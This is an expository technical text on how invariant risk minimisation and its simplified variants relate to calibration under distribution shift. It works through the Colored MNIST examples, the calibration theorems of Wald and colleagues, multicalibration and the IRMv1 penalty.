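# Calibration of Invariant Risk Minimisation Variants Under Distribution Shift

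## Environments, invariant risk minimisation and calibrated probabilities

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it uses only the relationships between input and label that hold in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because classifiers often work well on data like their training data but badly on other data. Researchers usually judge such methods by accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. But a classifier also attaches a probability to each answer, and anyone who acts on that probability needs to know whether it still matches how often such answers are correct after the data have changed.

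In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from some American hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from others. One network, trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places. (The AUC is the chance that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) On patients from Indiana University's hospital network, the AUC fell to 0.815. That figure is rough because Indiana contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.885, is well below 0.931.

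The likely reason is that the network used the hospital as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A separate network correctly identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues then resampled the data so that pneumonia was about ten times as common in one training hospital as in the other. Compared with a balanced mixture, this raised the score on new patients from the same two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

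The predicted probabilities degraded more than the rankings did. In a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, the ideal slope is 1. The slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on NIH patients, to 10.4, for one trained at NIH and tested on Mount Sinai patients. With a slope of 0.047, a rise of 20 percentage points in the predicted probability corresponds to a rise of about one point in the observed frequency. The difference in pneumonia prevalence between the two hospitals probably explains much of this. Models can also fail when the hospitals are neither distant nor dissimilar. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes networks that did well on their own test data and poorly on outside data, even when all their training radiographs came from a single region.

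An environment, or domain, is one source of data with its own distribution, here one hospital system. In-distribution (ID) data come from the training environments, even if the individual patients are new. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from an environment not used in training, also called the target. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of marks that technicians put on X-rays. A feature can also vary in frequency without being spurious. Smoking is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others, but its effect on lung cancer is the same at all of them.

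### From empirical to invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average loss there. ERM looks for the model with the smallest total:

$$\min_f \sum_{e \in E_{train}} R^e(f)$$

A model trained to minimise total training error will use any feature that lowers it, whether or not the feature is a stable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of cows, which stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. In the pooled data, grass predicts cows very well. Keeping the two sets separate reveals that the strength of this relationship varies, which is a reason to distrust it. The usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys this information.

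IRM keeps the sets apart and splits the model into two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a predictor $\omega$, which turns the features into an output. The problem is then

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\omega} \sum_{e \in E_{train}} R^e(\omega \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega \in \arg\min_{\bar\omega} R^e(\bar\omega \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in E_{train}.$$

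The summed risk is the same as in ERM. IRM adds the constraint that, given the features, the same $\omega$ must be the best possible predictor in each training environment taken alone. For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the best predictor outputs the average label for each value of the features. The constraint therefore requires each feature value to have the same average label in every environment where it occurs. A representation that records only whether there is grass does not satisfy this. Suppose the other class is camels, each country's set holds as many camels as cows, and no camel stands on grass. A picture without grass then shows a cow about 17% of the time in the first country (20 cows to every 100 camels) and about 9% of the time in the second (10 to every 100). A representation that outputs a constant satisfies the constraint if the share of each class is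 the same in every environment, but it is useless for prediction. Minimising the summed risk steers the search away from it.

This problem is hard to solve because its constraint contains other optimisation problems. Checking a single candidate $\Phi$ requires training the best predictor on top of it separately for every environment, and each small change to $\Phi$ changes all of those best predictors. The optimisation is therefore "bi-level", or two-level, because the outer search over $\Phi$ contains an inner search for each environment. With deep networks, neither level can be solved exactly.

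Penalising the distance between the shared predictor and each environment's own best predictor, the obvious shortcut, also behaves badly. Arjovsky and colleagues tried it on a linear regression where the inner problem can be solved with a formula. As the representation shrank the spurious variable towards zero, each environment's best predictor put an ever larger weight on it to compensate, and the penalty jumped at the solution they wanted.

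Practitioners therefore use simplified objectives, including IRMv1 from the original paper and later variants such as IB-IRM, PAIR, IRM Game and BIRM. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) points out that none of them has generally beaten well-tuned ERM on OOD accuracy. Even an exact solution would guarantee invariance only across the training environments, since the constraint covers no others. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance extends to unseen environments for linear data, given enough sufficiently different training environments, but they had no such proof for the nonlinear case.

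### Confidence and calibration

The confidence of a classifier is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. Calibration is agreement between such probabilities and observed frequencies. Take 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 80%. If 80 turn out correct, the classifier is calibrated at that level; if only 65 do, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. In symbols, with predicted class $\hat Y$ and confidence $\hat P$, perfect calibration requires

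$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper on which most current work on the subject builds. They compared an older 5-layer network with a modern 110-layer one on the same image task. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 100%, and that this extra certainty is not justified on new data.

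For tasks with two classes, Wald and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition. Among all cases to which the model assigns probability $\alpha$ of class 1, a share $\alpha$ must belong to class 1. This rules out a model that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other by amounts that cancel out.

Either way, calibration is a property of a model together with a distribution. Guo and colleagues assumed throughout their treatment of correction methods that training, validation and test data share one distribution, and that is the assumption a move to a new hospital breaks. Pooling can hide the damage as well. Wald and colleagues imagine a classifier that outputs 0.9 for a group of patients, of whom 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. With equal numbers from each, the pooled frequency is 90% and the classifier looks perfect, though its probability is wrong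 in both places. Multi-domain calibration is the stronger requirement that the probabilities hold in each environment separately. (The summary measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, ECE, an average gap between confidence and accuracy.)

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

What IRM can be expected to do depends on how the environments differ. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of change in the features that do not determine the label. In correlation shift, the same feature values occur in training and in the target, but their link to the label changes. For example, grass still appears in the target images, but now with camels. In diversity shift, the target contains feature values that were absent from training, such as pencil sketches for a model trained only on photographs. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) treats diversity shift as a generalisation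 of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of a label given the input does not.

Ye and colleagues also put numbers on the two. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the target distribution and $z$ a value of the non-causal features. $S$ is the set of values that occur in only one of the two distributions, $T$ the set of values that occur in both. Then

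$$D_{div} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{cor} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that rarely occur in one of the distributions. Since $z$ is not observed directly in real images, Ye and colleagues estimate it from a network trained to tell the two environments apart. Most of the datasets they measured lie close to one of the two axes.

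The definitions assume that each class is as common in the target data as in the training data. The pneumonia case violates this badly (34.2% against about 1%), so the base rate can change between hospitals along with other shifts. Ye and colleagues suggest reweighting the samples to remove the change in base rate, which works for a benchmark with known labels but is harder for a hospital that has no labels yet.

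### A two-feature version of Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues adapted it into Colored MNIST, a test of spurious correlation. Digits 0–4 get label 0 and digits 5–9 get label 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Each image is tinted red or green based on its final label, and the strength of the correlation between tint and label differs by environment.

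Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced this to two binary features, shape and colour, so that everything can be worked out by hand. The two labels are equally common, and shape and colour are independent given the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment.

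| Accuracy of a predictor that uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |

Both colours are equally common in all three environments, so there is no diversity shift. The correlation shift is 0.1 between the two training environments and 0.8 between the first training environment and the test environment. The method therefore has to infer from a small difference between the training environments that colour may fail completely as a predictor in the test environment.

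ERM uses both features but relies more on colour. With enough data and equal weight on the two training environments, it assigns a probability of about 94% to the class that shape and colour both indicate, and about 65% to the class that colour indicates when the two conflict. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated on the pooled training data. In the test environment, the 94% predictions are correct 25% of the time and the 65% predictions about 4% of the time, so average confidence is 74% while accuracy is 10%. The shape-only predictor always has 75% confidence and is correct 75% of the time in every environment.

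Exact IRM picks the shape-only predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that only this predictor and the constant predictor, which ignores its input, are invariant over the whole family of such environments, and the constant has the higher loss. They also report that ERM does worse than the constant in the test environment, with a squared loss of 0.985, compared with 0.5 for the constant and 0.375 for IRM.

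Real networks trained on the full images give less clear-cut results. In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment, while their practical version of IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the ceiling of 75%. The practical version of IRM therefore removed most of the dependence on colour, but the gap between its two scores suggests that some remained.

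### The image datasets

Yoshida and Naganuma compared the calibration of the simplified objectives on Colored MNIST and three datasets from the diversity-shift group. *Moment Alignment* (2025), for example, still uses the same four datasets.

In Rotated MNIST, the label is the digit itself, with ten classes, and the environments are rotation angles from 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. Yoshida and Naganuma test on the upright digits, which are at one end of the range, so the model has to extrapolate.

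PACS contains 9,991 images in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists its seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Art paintings are the target.

VLCS has 10,729 photographs in five classes (bird, car, chair, dog, person). Its environments are four existing photo collections: PASCAL VOC, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09 (*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2022). The differences between environments are subtler than in PACS because all the images are photographs and only how they were collected varies. PASCAL VOC is the target environment.

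All four datasets come from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) to compare training methods under equal conditions. Its first release covered seven datasets and nine methods, including IRM, and the comparison involved training 45,900 networks. Carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. It also beat earlier published results, partly because it used a larger network and data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes during training), but every method in the suite had these advantages too.

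Ye and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Most of the methods they tested beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of shift. On four datasets with mainly diversity shift, IRM and ERM performed about equally, averaging 70.3% and 70.5% accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect, because IRM is designed to discard features whose link to the label varies, while the main difficulty in these datasets is that the target data look unfamiliar. Of the four datasets in the calibration comparison, only Colored MNIST poses the problem IRM was designed to solve.

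## Why calibration can serve as a test of invariance

Until data from a new environment arrive, a developer can check a model only in its training environments. Wald and colleagues argue that calibration is a good property to check, because a classifier that is calibrated in every training environment is also invariant across them. They proved this for any binary classifier. They also proved that, given enough training environments, a linear model on Gaussian data that is calibrated in all of them ignores the spurious features.

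### Invariant classifiers and calibrated classifiers

Take a classifier $f$ that outputs the probability of class 1, with a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1. Collect all cases in environment $e$ that receive the same output $\alpha$, and count the share that belong to class 1. Wald and colleagues call $f$ invariant if this share is the same in any two training environments where $\alpha$ occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha, E=e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha, E=e'].$$

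Multi-domain calibration also requires the share to equal the output:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha, E=e] = \alpha \quad \text{for every } e \in E_{train}.$$

So invariance requires that when a model outputs 80%, the outcome occurs equally often in every environment, and calibration requires that frequency to be 80%. Fairness research uses the same two conditions, with demographic groups in place of environments. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out that they are called "test fairness" and "well-calibration" in that field.

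In the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour and predicts with 85% confidence is calibrated on the pooled training data but meets neither condition.

### Lemma 1: one transformation repairs an invariant classifier

Calibration in every training environment implies invariance, since shares that all equal $\alpha$ also equal each other. The reverse does not hold. Yoshida and Naganuma give the example of a model that is overconfident by 0.1 in every environment, so that an output of 80% always goes with a frequency of 70%. This model is invariant but miscalibrated. (Their formula adds 0.1 to the output where it should subtract it, and so describes an underconfident model, but the point is the same.)

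Lemma 1 of Wald and colleagues shows that any invariant model $f$ can be recalibrated with a single function $g$, so that $g(f(X))$ is calibrated in every training environment and has a squared error no higher than that of $f$ in any of them. The proof uses the fact that, in each environment, the function of $f(X)$ with the lowest squared error is the average label for each output value. Because $f$ is invariant, these averages are the same in all environments, so the same $g$ is the best choice for all of them.

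Suppose a classifier uses only shape but outputs 85% where the true frequency is 75%, and 15% where it is 25%. Its squared error is 0.1975 in every environment. Changing these outputs to 75% and 25% lowers the error to 0.1875 and makes the classifier calibrated everywhere.

Without the condition on squared error, the lemma would establish very little, because when the two classes are equally common in every environment, replacing every output with 50% calibrates any classifier. For the colour-only classifier, however, this replacement raises the squared error in the two training environments from about 0.09 and 0.16 to 0.25 in both.

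Miscalibration alone therefore does not prove that a model relies on spurious features. It matters whether one correction fits all environments, so Yoshida and Naganuma compare calibration errors across environments as well as measuring their level. Exact IRM is stricter than this notion of invariance, because with the usual losses its shared predictor must output the true frequency in every training environment. A model that is overconfident by 0.1 everywhere is invariant in the sense of Wald and colleagues, but it does not solve the IRM problem.

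### A calibrated classifier can be useless

The two-feature example is small enough to list the calibrated classifiers by hand. Shape and colour have four combinations, and a calibrated classifier may give each its own output or give some of them the same output. If the classifier treats the two labels symmetrically, six possibilities remain in each environment. The table gives the probability of label 1, first when both features indicate label 1, then when shape indicates label 1 and colour indicates label 0.

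| What the classifier uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| shape and colour | 96%, 25% | 92%, 43% |
| colour only | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% |
| both, but 50% when they conflict | 96%, 50% | 92%, 50% |
| both, but 50% when they agree | 50%, 25% | 50%, 43% |
| shape only | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% |
| nothing | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

Only the last two rows are the same in both environments. Wald and colleagues reach this result geometrically. The classifiers calibrated in one environment are isolated points, and the two environments have only two of these points in common, the shape-only classifier and the constant classifier.

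A model that always predicts 50% is calibrated in every environment because half the labels in each are 1. But it has no sharpness, meaning that its predictions never depart from the base rate, so they give no information about any particular case. Calibration is therefore a sensible test only for models that also predict well, and Wald and colleagues' calibration-based methods (a selection rule, post-processing and a training penalty called CLOvE) all combine it with accuracy or an ordinary loss.

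### From the training environments to new ones

Lemma 1 concerns the training environments only. Wald and colleagues note one easy extension: a classifier calibrated in several environments is also calibrated in any environment whose distribution is a linear combination of theirs. The weights may even be negative. In the two-feature example, the test environment is such a combination of training environments 1 and 2:

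$$P_{test} = 8\,P_2 - 7\,P_1,$$

since colour agrees with the label $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$ of the time there. Exact calibration in both training environments therefore guarantees exact calibration in the test environment, although the colour correlation there is reversed.

The same arithmetic shows that the guarantee is fragile, because small calibration errors in training can grow by a factor of up to 15 (8 plus 7) in the test environment. The ERM predictor for this example reaches that limit. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy is 4.3 percentage points in each training environment and 64 points in the test environment. It is underconfident in the first training environment and overconfident in the second by the same amount, so comparing only the sizes of the two errors would show no difference.

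### Theorem 1: linear classifiers

Theorem 1 covers environments that are not linear combinations of the training ones, at the price of strong assumptions about the data. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same frequencies in every environment. Given the label, the features are Gaussian. The stable features $X_{st}$ have the same distribution everywhere, while the distribution of the spurious features $X_{sp}$ depends on the environment $i$:

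$$X_{st} \mid Y=y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{st}, \Sigma_{st}), \qquad X_{sp} \mid Y=y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

The classifier computes a weighted sum $s = w_{st}^\top x_{st} + w_{sp}^\top x_{sp}$, adds a constant and turns the result into a probability with an invertible function such as the logistic function. Let $d_{sp}$ be the number of spurious features and $k$ the number of training environments. By the theorem, if $k > 2d_{sp}$, the environments lie in "general position" and the classifier is calibrated in all of them, then $w_{sp} = 0$. The classifier is then also calibrated in every other environment of this family, including those where the spurious correlation reverses.

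The proof rests on how the score $s$ relates to the label. In environment $i$, the log-odds of the label are a straight line in $s$, with slope $2m_i/v_i$, where

$$m_i = w_{st}^\top \mu_{st} + w_{sp}^\top \mu_i, \qquad v_i = w_{st}^\top \Sigma_{st} w_{st} + w_{sp}^\top \Sigma_i w_{sp}.$$

Calibration requires a given score to have the same log-odds everywhere, so $m_i/v_i$ must be equal in all environments. A classifier with $w_{sp}=0$ meets this requirement automatically. For any other classifier, each environment adds an equation. After rescaling the weights so that the common ratio is 1, the equations are

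$$w_{sp}^\top \Sigma_i w_{sp} - \mu_i^\top w_{sp} = c \quad \text{for every environment } i,$$

with the same constant $c$ throughout. With enough sufficiently different environments, only $w_{sp}=0$ solves them all.

General position makes "sufficiently different" precise. For every non-zero vector $x$ with $d_{sp}$ entries, the vectors formed by appending a 1 to each $\Sigma_i x + \mu_i$ must span $d_{sp}+1$ dimensions. Wald and colleagues prove that sets of environments violating this condition have measure zero, so environments with randomly drawn parameters would almost never violate it. If the spurious features within each environment are uncorrelated and have equal variances, $d_{sp}+2$ environments are enough, one more than IRM needs.

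An example with one stable and one spurious feature shows why two environments are too few. Let the two labels be equally common, and let the stable feature have mean 1 (times the label) and variance 1. The spurious feature has mean 2 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 1 and variance 1 in the second. A classifier that gives both features a weight of 1 then has $m_1/v_1 = 3/3$ and $m_2/v_2 = 2/2$, so it can be perfectly calibrated in both environments. It is also the best possible classifier in both, so exact IRM would choose it too. Now let the spurious feature have mean $-1$ and variance 1 in a new environment. There $m = 0$, so the score carries no information about the label. Half the predictions would still have a confidence above 87%, but only half of those would be correct. In a third training environment, this classifier would have been miscalibrated unless the spurious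 feature's mean equalled its variance there too.

### Theorem 2: regression with shifting causes

In Theorem 1 the label influences all the features, as an illness produces symptoms. Theorem 2 adds features that influence the label, such as smoking, and lets their distribution vary between environments. The task is now to predict a number:

$$Y = w_c^{*\top} X_c + \text{noise}, \qquad X_{sp} = Y\mu_i + \text{noise}.$$

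A calibrated regressor here must get both the mean and the spread of $Y$ right for each of its outputs. Let $d_c$ be the number of causal features. With more than $\max\{d_c+2,\, d_{sp}\}$ environments and mild conditions on how they differ, a linear regressor calibrated in all of them must give the spurious features zero weight and the causal features their true weights $w_c^*$. With five causal and ten spurious features, that takes 11 environments. (Theorem 1 would require 21 for ten spurious features.)

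One of the conditions is that the average label differs between at least two environments. No single constant can match two different averages, so this condition rules out the constant prediction, which Theorem 1 allows.

### Where the guarantees stop

Wald and colleagues regard the theorems more as motivation than as a full justification for using multi-domain calibration in practice. Lemma 1 applies to deep networks as well as linear models, but the guarantee for unseen environments does not extend to deep networks. PACS and VLCS also leave only three environments for training, and Rotated MNIST leaves only five. Even if the theorem applied to networks, it would therefore cover at most one or two spurious features, and nobody knows how many a network can extract from an image.

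The theorems also assume unlimited data. If a predictor outputs 80% for 100 cases, the observed frequency has a standard error of 4 percentage points, about the size of the average error that revealed the ERM predictor's reliance on colour.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much data it takes to find the invariant features in a related linear-Gaussian model. They measure the diversity of the environments by $\gamma$, which is how far the average of a spurious feature moves between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. If $\gamma = 0$, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. Otherwise, in a setting where the label drives the shifts, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

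$$\frac{d_{inv}(d - d_{inv})}{|E_{train}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $d_{inv}$ the number of invariant dimensions among them. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data requirement, while doubling the number of environments only halves it. This supports their conclusion that a few diverse environments can be worth more than many similar ones. Number still matters, however. Their result requires the environments to differ along every spurious direction, and the differences between the means of $k$ environments span at most $k-1$ directions.

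Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of samples, but no fast algorithm can. This result rests on an unproven assumption that a related search problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case. Still, it means that training can fail to find an invariant predictor even when the data determine one.

A changing base rate causes a different problem, because a classifier can then fail the test without using a spurious feature. Wald and colleagues assume that the environment does not affect the label directly. In Theorem 2, the average label may vary, but only because the causal features vary. Suppose instead that the environment does affect the label directly, and that label 1 makes up 10% of the cases in a new environment of the two-feature example instead of 50%, while shape still agrees with the label 75% of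 the time. Only 25% of the cases whose shape indicates label 1 then have that label, but the shape-only classifier still outputs 75%, so it fails the test. In the pneumonia data, a calibration failure could likewise come from the difference in prevalence, from a shortcut or from both.

### Multicalibration

Environments are one way to divide the data into groups. Multicalibration, an idea from fairness research, requires calibration within many groups at once, and the groups may overlap, like women, people over 60 and smokers. In symbols, for every function $h$ in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$,

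$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)] = 0.$$

If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, this is ordinary calibration within the group. But $h$ can also take other values and act as a weight. Under covariate shift, weighting each training case by the density ratio $p_{target}(x)/p_{train}(x)$ turns an average over the training data into an average over the target data. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains that ratio, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the training data is therefore also calibrated on the target data, even if no target labels are available.

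It is hard to know whether $\mathcal{H}$ contains the density ratio. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, study a procedure that repeatedly finds the group with the worst systematic error and corrects the predictor for it. They show that the final predictor can be multicalibrated over a much richer class than the groups the procedure checks, and that success under covariate shift depends on how well this class represents the density ratio. They also find a trade-off between calibration and prediction error, so it is important to stop the procedure early. In one of their simulations, a random forest often predicted better overall than a linear model but had larger systematic errors within groups.

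Covariate shift excludes the case IRM was designed for, in which the relationship between features and label changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers this case by letting the weights depend on the label too. The weight for environment $e$ is $h_e(x,y) = p_e(x,y)/p(x,y)$, where $p$ is the density of the pooled data. Calibration under $h_e$ amounts to calibration in environment $e$, so multicalibration on the pooled data with these weights is equivalent to multi-domain calibration.

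Wu and colleagues prove that calibration under every weight in the class is equivalent to invariance. They use IRM's stricter definition of invariance, so their result is consistent with the example of the model that is overconfident by 0.1. Unlike Lemma 1, their result also covers approximate calibration. If the mean squared calibration error under each weight is at most $\alpha$, no transformation of the output can lower the squared error in any environment by more than $2\sqrt{\alpha}$. For an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, this limit is 0.02. The guarantee extends to any target distribution whose density ratio is in the class, even if it was not a training environment.

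Enlarging the class to cover more possible targets has a limit. The true conditional probability satisfies every condition when the weights depend only on $x$, but once they depend on $y$, the conditions can conflict, so protection against one shift can rule out protection against another. For example, the weight $h(x,y) = y$ would force the prediction to equal the label in every case, which is impossible if the labels are noisy. Wu and colleagues show that a calibrated predictor can satisfy exactly those weights that are linear combinations of density ratios for distributions in which it is invariant.

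They turned the theory into an algorithm for regression. It groups the cases by predicted value and, within each group, fits the label using estimates of which environment a case came from. It then retrains the model on the fitted values and repeats. In predicting income, with occupations as environments, the algorithm had an error of 0.428 on new occupations, compared with 0.487 for ERM, 0.466 for IRM and 0.455 for the best of the other methods. A model trained directly on target data reached 0.332. In estimating poverty from satellite images, the algorithm achieved a correlation of 0.50 against ERM's 0.48, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither task involves classification, so the results do not show that the algorithm improves a classifier's probabilities.

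Unlabelled data from the target can also help bound the error there. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) derives such a bound from multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires errors to average out within each group without splitting the cases by predicted value. The target error is at most the sum of two terms, plus a small tolerance. The first term measures how differently the model compares with other classifiers on the training and target inputs, and unlabelled data suffice to estimate it. The second is the lowest sum of training and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Earlier bounds also included the lowest training error, which Stavropoulos removes.

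The combined-error term cannot be dropped from the bound, and estimating it requires target labels. In the two-feature example the term is 0.5, because the best single classifier, which uses only shape, is wrong 25% of the time in both training and test. The bound therefore guarantees nothing better than guessing, even though calibration in two environments is enough to single out shape in this example.

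## What each simplified objective asks of the predicted probabilities

Exact IRM requires a model to output the true label frequency for every feature value in every training environment. IRMv1 checks only one number per environment. IB-IRM and PAIR add terms to that check, and BIRM estimates it differently. IRM Game keeps more of the original constraint, but it trains predictors that compete with each other, and this training may never converge.

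### From the constraint to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty in the training loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that balances it against the summed risk. The penalty measures how much the shared predictor $\omega$ violates the equations that each environment's best linear predictor satisfies under squared error, rather than the distance between the two predictors. It changes smoothly with the representation and is zero exactly when $\omega$ is optimal.

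That left a loophole. Dividing the representation by 1,000 and multiplying $\omega$ by 1,000 changes no prediction but makes the penalty tiny. They closed it by fixing $\omega$ and training only $\Phi$. For linear models, they showed that $\omega$ can even be the number 1, in which case $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself. The general form is

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in E_{train}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

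The derivative is the rate at which the loss in environment $e$ would change if all outputs grew by a common factor.

In a task with two classes, the output is a logit $z$, which can be any real number. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into the probability of class 1. With the label $y$ coded as 0 or 1, the cross-entropy loss of the rescaled logit is $\log(1+e^{wz}) - ywz$. Its derivative at $w=1$ is $(\sigma(z)-y)z$, so the IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$ is the square of

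$$g_e = \mathbb{E}_e[(\sigma(z) - y)\,z].$$

If $g_e$ is positive, smaller logits would lower the loss, so the model is overconfident on the whole. If it is negative, the model is underconfident. If it is zero, no rescaling would lower the loss, so temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by one number, would change nothing in that environment. With more than two classes, the same factor multiplies all the logits, so there is still one $g_e$ per environment.

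### A single moment of calibration

A classifier that is calibrated in an environment has zero IRMv1 penalty there. Among examples with a given logit $z$, the average label equals $\sigma(z)$, so $\sigma(z)-y$ averages to zero. Multiplying by $z$ and averaging over all logits still gives zero.

The converse fails because errors at different confidence levels can cancel. Suppose half the predictions have 60% confidence and are correct 71% of the time, while the other half have 90% confidence and are correct 88% of the time. The logits are 0.41 and 2.20, so an error at 90% counts more than five times as much as one of the same size at 60%. The 11-point underconfidence at 60% therefore offsets the 2-point overconfidence at 90%. The penalty is nearly zero, although confidence and accuracy differ by more than 6 points on average.

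At a predicted probability of 50%, the logit is zero, so errors there add nothing to the penalty. A model that always outputs 50% therefore has no penalty, even if 90% of the labels are 1. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed this kind of case and relied on the summed risk to rule it out. They left open whether other non-invariant predictors could keep both the summed risk and the penalty low.

### How large $\lambda$ has to be

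In the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, consider a predictor that uses only colour and always has 85% confidence. Its logits are $\pm 1.735$. In the training environment where colour is right 90% of the time, $g = (0.85 - 0.90) \times 1.735 = -0.087$. In the one where it is right 80% of the time, $g = +0.087$, so the penalty is about 0.0075 in each.

The summed cross-entropy loss of this predictor is 0.845. The shape-only predictor with 75% confidence has no penalty but a loss of 1.125. Of these two, IRMv1 prefers shape-only if

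$$\lambda > \frac{1.125 - 0.845}{2 \times 0.0075} \approx 18.6$$

(computed with unrounded values).

The ERM predictor, which uses both features, has a loss of 0.709 and a penalty of only 0.0033 per environment, so shape-only has a lower objective value only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. Even then, shape-only does not minimise the objective. Minimising it numerically over all predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically gives the following probabilities for the class that shape indicates.

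| $\lambda$ | Colour agrees with shape | Colour contradicts shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 94% | 35% |
| 100 | 91% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 74% |
| no limit | 75% | 75% |

At $\lambda = 100$, the model's predicted class already depends only on shape, so its accuracy is 75% in every environment. But its confidence still depends on colour. In the test environment, predictions made with 91% confidence are correct 25% of the time, and those made with 64% confidence are correct 96% of the time. Accuracy does not reveal this miscalibration, and neither does average confidence, which is 72% in the test environment, close to the 75% accuracy.

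Some dependence on colour remains at any finite $\lambda$. Adding a small weight on colour to the shape-only predictor lowers the loss in proportion to that weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square, so a small enough weight always lowers the total objective.

IRMv1 penalises uniform overconfidence more heavily than this use of colour. A shape-only predictor with 85% confidence has $g = 0.173$ in both environments and a penalty of 0.030 in each, four times that of the colour-only predictor. Yet the shape-only predictor is invariant in the sense of Wald and colleagues, and a single correction would calibrate it in every environment. Much of the penalty's effect on a network may therefore be to reduce general overconfidence in the training environments. That improves the probabilities there, but it is weak evidence that the network has stopped using a spurious feature.

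### A non-invariant predictor with no penalty

Kamath and colleagues answered the question the original paper had left open by proving that IRMv1 can yield a predictor that uses colour, even with unlimited data and an unlimited $\lambda$. In their example with cross-entropy loss, shape agrees with the label 95% of the time, and colour agrees with it 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments. Exact IRM yields the shape-only predictor, with 95% confidence throughout. The table below compares IRMv1's predictor with the frequencies implied by the set-up. In the last column, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

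| | Predicted probability of the class shape indicates | Frequency, training environment 1 | Frequency, training environment 2 | Frequency, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with shape | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 67.9% |
| Colour contradicts shape | 71.2% | 67.9% | 82.6% | 99.4% |

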